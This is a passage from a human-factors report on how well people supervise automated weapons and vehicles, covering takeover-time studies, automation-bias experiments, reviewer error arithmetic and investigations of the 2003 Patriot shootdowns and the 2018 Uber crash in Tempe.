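Full automation of the classifications did well on most measures. While it worked, it classified every vessel correctly. It also lowered workload without reducing situation awareness, performance on the other tasks or return-to-manual performance. Recommendations also lowered workload, but people who received them did worse on the tasks that were not automated, perhaps because considering each recommendation took time.

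Participants whose software acted by itself were less likely to notice when it failed than those who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. They could still do the work by hand, but many did not know that they needed to.

A good return-to-manual score can hide this problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of people who receive recommendations notice a failure, compared with 50% of those whose software acts alone, and that everyone who notices then gets 90% of the classifications right. A test of manual skill alone would find no difference between the groups. But after a failure, the chance that someone both notices it and classifies the next vessel correctly is 72% in the first group and 45% in the second. This whole difference arises in the time-to-notice part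 of the time budget, so training people to classify vessels faster by hand would do little to reduce it.

Software can also fail by doing nothing. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulation of air traffic control in which automation helped to detect aircraft on conflicting courses. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to do so themselves, and those who had worked with less automation were faster. The corresponding failure in air defence would be a system that never engages a missile. A crew used to judging the system's actions might be slow to notice that it had not acted.

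Both results fit the general pattern, but they suggest different remedies. The submarine experiment supports making wrong actions easier to notice. The air traffic result supports leaving people more of the work, although they may then have less attention for other tasks.

### A test with serving aviators

Research with experienced military personnel is less common, and some of the most recent work examines the moment when control changes hands rather than automation failure. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a simple simulator: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel in a set of tanks.

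The software could take over any of these jobs. In practice, adaptive automation would monitor a pilot's heart rate, eyes or behaviour for signs of overload, but these measurements are still too noisy to rely on. Vogl and colleagues instead used a model that estimated workload from the jobs under way, and the software automated whichever job it predicted would reduce workload the most. In some sessions it did this without the aviator's approval, while in others it suggested the change and left the aviator to switch the automation on. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the software was doing and why.

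Aviators understood the situation better across these transitions when they controlled the change, a large effect (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). They were also better at judging how much to rely on the automation, and spent less effort checking work the software was already doing.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the explanations increased workload, and aviators understood and anticipated events better without them. Lecture slides from NASA, by contrast, recommend transparency as a way to limit the greater problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. Both could be right, because an extra panel takes attention during normal work, when the pilot hardly needs it, but might save time when something has gone wrong. Vogl and colleagues suggest that designers leave the explanations out by default and show them on demand or in particular phases of a flight.

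The experiment doesn't show that voluntary changes would help in a takeover after a failure, because the aviators could choose when to hand a job to software that worked. When a recogniser fails in fog, the operator can't choose when to take over, and may have to do so when busiest. The aviators had also slept more than seven hours on average and avoided alcohol for a day, so they were in better condition than many crews in war.

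### What driving studies measure

Most of these experiments show which arrangement makes recovery faster or more accurate, but they don't give a number of seconds that a planner could compare with a time budget. Research on automated cars has produced many such numbers. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of takeover from automated driving, while the 2014 review covered only nine experiments on recovery.

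In a typical study, a car drives itself in a simulator while the driver does something else. The car then signals the driver to take over, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to touch the wheel or press a pedal. This reaction time is easy to record and compare between studies, but it can be much shorter than the time the driver needs to regain full control.

One study of automated driving separated takeover into physically taking control, looking at the road and stabilising the vehicle. Performance took 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover to return to normal, which agreed with some earlier observations. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 450 to 750 metres in that time. Many of the drivers may have driven adequately over this distance, but measuring only the time until they took the wheel would have missed the period in which they drove worse than usual.

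Understanding a scene also takes longer than moving a hand. Lu, Coster and de Winter studied how long people need to grasp a traffic situation in 2017. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a US policy group's case for a five-second minimum delay before some AI-recommended attacks, draws two rough limits from driving research. People can't build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. ARI doesn't name the driving studies, so these limits are better taken as an indication than as a standard. A driver can still grab the wheel within two seconds of an alarm, an excellent reaction time, before having any clear idea of what the surrounding cars are doing.

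An average reaction time can leave out the people who never took over. If eight of ten drivers take over after an average of 4 seconds and two never respond, the average for those who responded is still 4 seconds, even though one takeover in five failed. Planners therefore need both the share of people who never took over and the times of those who did.

When the timing starts is just as important. Many driving studies start timing at the car's takeover request, so their results leave out the time a person would need to discover the problem unaided. The submarine experiment suggests that discovering the problem can be the hardest part. If a car issues a takeover request 5 seconds after its camera first misreads the road, and the driver responds 3 seconds later, the measured reaction time is 3 seconds, but the error has lasted for 8 seconds.

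### From the road to the weapon console

The distinction between reacting, understanding and regaining steady control probably applies to weapons too. An operator who presses a button quickly may not yet know whether it was the right one. The finding that performance can remain poor after a person formally takes over is also relevant to a crew that must continue a defence by hand.

The times measured in drivers are much harder to transfer to air defence. A driver who looks up sees the road directly and can compare it with what the car is doing. An air-defence operator usually sees only a display, which may show the machine's mistake. Most drivers have also practised driving by hand for years, whereas a missile crew may never have conducted a real engagement. A driver can usually reduce the danger by braking, but a crew that stops firing may save a friendly aircraft or let a missile through.

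These differences suggest that weapon operators would be slower than drivers, but other differences suggest they would be faster. Armed forces select and train their operators, and several members of a crew may be watching the same track. Drivers also need time to become steady because steering requires continuous small corrections, but an operator who only has to cancel a launch gives a single command. The 15 to 25 seconds from the driving study could greatly overestimate the time needed to do that.

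The operator's next task therefore matters more than whether the machine is a car or a weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator needs 4 seconds to understand each track. Checking one doubtful track before cancelling its engagement takes 4 seconds, but an operator taking over the defence against eight tracks needs 32 seconds to understand them all, and some will have moved in the meantime. Reporting a single "takeover time" for a weapon console would hide this difference.

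Direct evidence from other fields is sparse. A 2025 review of research on handovers of control in drones, crewed aircraft, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control included 52 of the 188 publications it examined in full. It found proposals for better interfaces, training, automation and organisation, but concluded that there was still little research and that the benefits of these measures were poorly understood. Armed forces could fill part of the gap by inserting unannounced faults into exercises and publishing how long crews took to notice them, understand them and restore a safe defence, while keeping sensitive details secret.

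Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a takeover in a system built from AI agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An officer who distrusts an option may have to find out which sources the agents consulted, which they ignored and at what step they went wrong, rather than just take hold of a control. Meanwhile, other agents may continue to work from the same mistake.

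Richard and colleagues warn that people have less time to intervene when agents delegate to one another, and that having an operator present does not prove there is oversight. They did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments on people, which the testing practices they reviewed did not include. They add that researchers can't judge whether an operator relies on a system too much or too little until they have defined a baseline for the system's performance. Such a baseline is hard to maintain for agents that change as they accumulate memories.

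## Experiments and surveys on overruling a machine

People in experiments accept many wrong recommendations from machines, even though rejecting a recommendation should be easier than taking over from a failed system. They also reject good recommendations, so a force that teaches its reviewers to be more suspicious may only replace one error with the other.

### Measuring automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software didn't mark it.

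Researchers measure errors of commission by giving wrong advice on some trials and counting how often people follow it. To measure errors of omission, they withhold an alert about something a person could have found and count how often people miss it. Both measurements need a comparison group working without the machine, because unaided people make mistakes too. In a hypothetical experiment, if 30% of unaided volunteers call the bus a launcher and 45% do so after seeing the wrong label, the label accounts for 15 percentage points.

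A common shortcut is to have each volunteer make a judgement, see the machine's advice and judge again, and then to calculate the share who changed their answer. This share doesn't measure bias, because someone who replaces a wrong answer with a right one has used the machine well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore sort the responses by whether the advice was right.

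| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Rejecting advice doesn't always show aversion, since the person may simply be confident in their own answer. Experiments that measure aversion by whether people reject advice also can't detect errors of omission.

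### Military decision aids under time pressure

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. In 2004, the engineer Mary Cummings applied this research to decision aids for time-critical military work. She argued that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once they accept a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she added that such aids can create ethical problems of accountability. An operator who feels that the computer chose the target may feel less responsible for checking it.

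An experiment on planning Tomahawk missile strikes supports part of this argument. Planners matching missiles with missions used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using a computer more may be the best way to finish when time is short. It becomes automation bias if people also accept more of the computer's wrong answers, and the frequency of use doesn't show whether the planners did.

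### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each volunteer judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after the volunteer's first answer, and the volunteer could switch to it. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

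People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

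The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Its upper end also includes few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 in the data answered both knowledge questions correctly. The volunteers got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. The volunteers seem to have taken some account of their own ability, since those with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

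The survey compared people who already differed in background and didn't train anyone, so the curve also doesn't show that a short course on AI would make operators more gullible.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people could remember reasonably well on their own whether a picture had been marked as enemy or civilian, but a robot's advice made them less accurate. Each volunteer saw eight aerial pictures in about five seconds, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteer identified the missing symbol from memory, heard whether the robot agreed, judged again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random half the time. It had told the volunteers that it could make mistakes, but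 not that its advice was random.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final judgements that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers' final judgements were less accurate than coin tosses would have been. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their judgements when an animated humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

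The volunteers had some reason to defer to the robot. The online group rated it considerably better at the task than themselves, and a person who believes a partner is more accurate should usually give way when they disagree. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. Most experiments on trust in machines reveal the right answer after each decision, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), and people then trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. An analyst in a new theatre may be closer to Holbrook's volunteers, because nobody may ever visit the place a missile hit and report what was there.

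The task tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resemble real military threat detection. They also set its difficulty so that people would feel uncertain. The reversal rates therefore show how often people defer when they doubt themselves and cannot check their answer. The rates would probably be lower for an officer who can zoom in on the picture or ask for another.

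### Cadets and officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of the easier rounds, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

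Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The academy selects its cadets, only 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, and the civilians had answered three years earlier in nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for the practice score removes some of this difference in skill, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

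The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and concludes that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. But these percentages are shares of 516 and 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a person who was already right and had nothing to change. If so, people rejected much less good advice than the figures suggest.

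The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it did not, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. Paying attention to testing is usually sensible, but it could mislead an officer whose extensively tested software is no longer accurate because it is working outside its operating envelope.

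*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also tested cadets, but with advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 US cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre, then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 48% changed their answer. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 93% of those cadets changed their answer again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

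The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these changes aren't errors. Some cadets might also have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. Still, many of the cadets' judgements depended on which consideration they had heard last, which is a warning about commanders who consult an adviser late in a decision.

Research on serving officers mostly measures attitudes, and an officer who expresses distrust in a survey may still approve a plausible recommendation at the end of a long shift. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that American service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a comparable power, and that their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War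 Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of an imagined system to see which ones affect people's answers.

### Language-model advisers and unused good advice

Much of the experimental evidence on language-model advisers comes from medicine. A doctor reviewing a model's diagnosis does somewhat similar work to a staff officer reviewing a model's assessment of an enemy plan, since both weigh incomplete evidence and can read the model's reasons. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when an advanced language model was wrong.

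Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have rejected the model's correct answers, or they may have prompted it poorly. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the scores which is right.

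*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that most randomised trials of such advisers have used written cases. It tested spoken consultations, in which the advice arrived while doctors were still asking questions. Military staff work can resemble either kind of trial. An officer who checks a finished intelligence summary has all the text in front of them, but one who receives suggestions during an operation may never form an independent view to compare them with.

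### When people catch a machine's mistakes

In the drone simulation, students who kept their first judgement when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who gave way. People whose first judgement was right also gave way less often. Volunteers were less willing to give up a judgement that the people in the picture were civilians than one that they were enemies, which suggests that fear of killing the wrong people made them more resistant.

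Professional experience partly protects people from accepting a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated mammograms correctly far less often when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

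| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Unlike Holbrook's volunteers, these readers were doing their own job and could study the images, yet the most experienced group was still 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Some of that difference could arise if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, but that wouldn't explain why the difference was so much larger for inexperienced readers than for experts.

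People also catch more mistakes when checking is easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that users defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An officer can check whether a machine has labeled a tank correctly by looking at the picture, but checking a language model's estimate of an enemy commander's intentions could take hours, and the officer may have asked for the estimate to save that time.

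Occasional mistakes by the machine may help too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Endsley's claim about reliability.

### When a reviewer reduces error

Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on both of their error rates and on the machine's. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 40% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrules 3% of its correct outputs. If the machine's error rate is e, the total error rate after review is

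0.6e + 0.03(1 − e).

The table applies this to 10,000 recommendations in familiar conditions and 10,000 in unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Machine's errors | 500 | 4,000 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 200 | 1,600 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 285 | 180 |
| Errors after review | 585 | 2,580 |
| Error rate after review | 5.85% | 25.8% |

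The same reviewer adds 85 errors in familiar conditions and removes 1,420 in unfamiliar ones. The reviewer introduces as many errors as they catch when the machine is wrong just under 7% of the time. Below that rate, they introduce more than they catch, because there are so many correct outputs and they have a 3% chance of spoiling each one.

Some military procedures already tell people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the US Navy, which instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

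The table counts all errors as equally harmful. In familiar conditions, the reviewer would still be worth having if an uncaught machine error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as overruling a correct output. That is easy to believe when the machine's error would kill civilians and the reviewer's would let a lorry escape. It is less clear in air defence, where wrongly overruling the machine could let a missile through.

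The reviewer's accuracy may also change with the conditions. Snow that hides a vehicle from the software may hide it from the reviewer too. A reviewer who catches only 10% of errors in the snow and wrongly overrules 10% of correct outputs would raise the error rate there from 40% to 42%.

If the original rates hold, a commander gains a lot by knowing which conditions apply. Suppose that 90% of recommendations come from familiar conditions and 10% from unfamiliar ones. The total error rate is 8.5% with no review, 7.8% if the reviewer checks everything, 7.1% if the reviewer checks only the unfamiliar cases, and 9.3% if the reviewer checks only the familiar ones. Moving from full review to review of only the unfamiliar cases therefore reduces errors slightly more than moving from no review to full review. An out-of-distribution detector could in principle identify the unfamiliar cases, but its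 missed cases and false alarms would reduce the gain.

### From volunteers to crews under fire

These experiments show that people defer to wrong advice and give some idea of when, but their percentages don't apply to trained crews. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would accept in testing. A crew that sees one error a month might be much less watchful than the volunteers, or might know its system well enough to recognise the error at once.

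The volunteers judged for themselves before they saw the advice, so they had an opinion to defend. Many military displays, however, show the machine's label from the start, and an operator may never form a separate opinion. This would tend to make deference more common than in the experiments, and harder to measure, because there would be no change of answer to count.

Danger could make operators either more or less likely to overrule a machine. A frightened operator might accept the machine's answer because there is no time to think, or might fire against its advice because waiting feels more dangerous. Cadets at a computer don't feel that fear, and they also lack the years of drills that might help an experienced crew cope with it.

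Most of the volunteers also worked alone, whereas a crew member has colleagues, superiors and rules. A colleague may notice what the operator missed, but a junior soldier may hesitate to contradict a system that the commander trusts. Organisations can suppress doubts for years. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence of the fault. The people responsible had plenty of time to check, so an experiment on how one person responds to one recommendation would have revealed little about why they failed.

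## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can study what laboratory experiments leave out, including fear, orders from superiors and faulty equipment. The two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are among the best-documented military cases. In both, an automated system made an error and the people in charge of it did not stop the attack. Patriot followed written rules, so its errors arose in situations those rules did not fit.

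### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second aircraft was lost, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The descent met the computer's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and a symbol on the display showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they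 did. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed its pilot and navigator.

Two IFF modes might have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's system. A power failure might have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies too, but the board still judged that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

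The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore did not have the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning to base. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the other Tornado had a working IFF and argues that a crew who knew the two were flying as a pair would have been more likely to override the computer.

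The board listed eight contributory factors. One was the classification criteria, which engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board considered these criteria far too broad and thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Another factor was firing doctrine and training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats rather than learning to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

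According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder. It found that the crew that fired had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules. A more alert crew with the same rules and information might well have fired too.

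### How long the crew had

The British board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds, and a 2026 policy paper repeats that figure and cites him. Hawley gave no source for the figure, and his sentence is about engagements with ballistic missiles, whereas the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

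The board's figure of about one minute is the better supported estimate for the whole decision. The board investigated this one event, and had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Hawley's team also read documents from the American inquiries, so his figure may describe a shorter interval, such as the time between a final prompt and the launch. That is a guess, and no published account reconciles the two figures.

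The choice between ten seconds and a minute affects what we can learn from the accident. Ten seconds would be too short for almost any detached operator to work out what was happening, so lack of time would be enough to explain the failure. A minute is three times as long as the detached operator needed in the earlier hypothetical time budget. But this crew had little information to work with, and their training discouraged them from using the minute to wait and watch the track. More time would have helped mainly by giving the aircraft's path a chance to change.

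### The standby procedure and the F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the engagement computer in automatic mode. The computer could still classify tracks and select targets, but it could not launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the trajectory of a "ghost" missile.

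The tactical director, the officer directing the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the computer used it to attack the false track. The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

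The standby procedure failed because setting a launcher to ready both prepared it to fire and removed the only thing preventing the computer from firing it. Semi-automatic mode keeps these steps separate. Under the standby procedure, a person was formally in the loop because nothing could launch without a human order, but the order that released the missile was an order to ready the launcher, not a decision to attack.

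The safeguard also gave people more to remember, and a safeguard that changes the effect of a familiar command can create a new way to fail. Before the Tornado was lost, an order to ready the launchers during an attack would have been routine. Afterwards, its effect depended on the mode of computers in other vehicles, operated by other people.

In 2007, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that the computer had classified a false track while the aircraft happened to be nearby. The later account implies a different remedy, because software that better distinguishes aircraft from missiles may not help with a track that no object produced.

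### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles. The other two were fratricides, or 18% of the total. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes a US F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. Nobody was hurt. That incident belongs in a count of dangerous encounters but not in Patriot's fratricide rate, because the aircraft attacked the battery.

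Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if they had been independent, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 52%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not fully independent, because the loss of the Tornado led directly to the procedure that played a part in the loss of the F/A-18.

The 18% is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft within its range that it attacked. If friendly aircraft had made 20,000 flights within range of Patriot batteries (an invented figure), the two shootdowns would amount to one per 10,000 flights. Because Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, even that low rate would make nearly a fifth of all its engagements wrong. This is the base-rate effect described earlier for recognisers, and it occurred even though Patriot hit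 every genuine target it engaged.

### What the Army's laboratory found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how such accidents had become possible. Official boards had already examined each engagement in detail. Vane worried about crews' lack of vigilance, their poor grasp of what their displays showed and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

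They began with how engineers had automated Patriot, which matched Bainbridge's warning about leftover tasks. Nobody had worked out exactly which tasks the automation left for the crew, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Over 25 years the crew's work had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army kept testing and training crews as if they still operated it by hand.

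Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach training courses or written procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened crews' trust in the system.

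Crew training emphasised rote drills. One official board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to the laboratory, these conditions made automation bias likely before anyone fired a missile, and the crews then did what the Army had taught and rewarded.

The laboratory has good evidence of what crews learned and what the Army knew about Patriot's faults, but weaker evidence of what the people involved were thinking. A crew that obeys a rule to fire in self-defence looks the same from outside as one that trusts the computer too much. The tactical director's mistake concerned the system's mode, which he would have needed to know however sceptical he was of the computer's classification.

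### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Batteries needed specific permission for each engagement, and getting it often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows. This effectively took Patriot out of combat. It fired no more missiles in that war, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

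The Army later replaced the standby procedure with a function called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement. This prevents automatic launches without treating the launcher's readiness as permission to fire. It also moves the crew from "on the loop" back to "in the loop", which adds a delay that matters most in a missile raid.

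In a 2006 operational test of upgraded Patriot software, the Army also tried out a new battalion-level coordination centre that would give decision-makers a better view of the airspace. The laboratory observed the test, in which errors like those of 2003 recurred often. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so organisers scripted parts of the test, which made it less informative about how the system would perform in war. The request to release the software to units nevertheless largely left out the human problems.

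Training improved less than equipment. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but the courses did not become substantially longer. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had distinguished routine expertise, for when the system works as it should, from the adaptive expertise that crews need when it does not. A demonstration course built around repeated, focused practice with expert instructors had positive results. Units could then buy more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the laboratory considered more important. Under its personnel rules, the Army also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert.

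### Tempe, 2018

The public evidence on Patriot has no second-by-second record of what the computer and the crew were doing, but such a record exists for the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with one operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and camera, and published its report in 2019.

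| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changes the label to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", the software finds her in the car's path, and a one-second delay on emergency action begins |
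| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg about 110 metres ahead, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Each time the software changed its label for her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Her crossing was unfamiliar input in the sense that the designers had not provided for it, but the NTSB did not test how far her appearance differed from the images used to train the software.

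Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard when the system raised false alarms about hazards. Anyone who sets the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector faces the same trade-off. In this crash, the changing labels were a usable sign of trouble more than four seconds before impact, but the system did not report them to the operator.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. An operator who relied on the alarm would have had only 0.2 seconds. She took the wheel just before impact but did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. Measuring takeover by when she first touched a control would therefore count a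 takeover before impact, even though it had no effect on the collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and not guarding against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. Hawley had warned the year before the crash that drivers of self-driving cars would not be able to drop what they were doing and take control quickly in an unusual situation.

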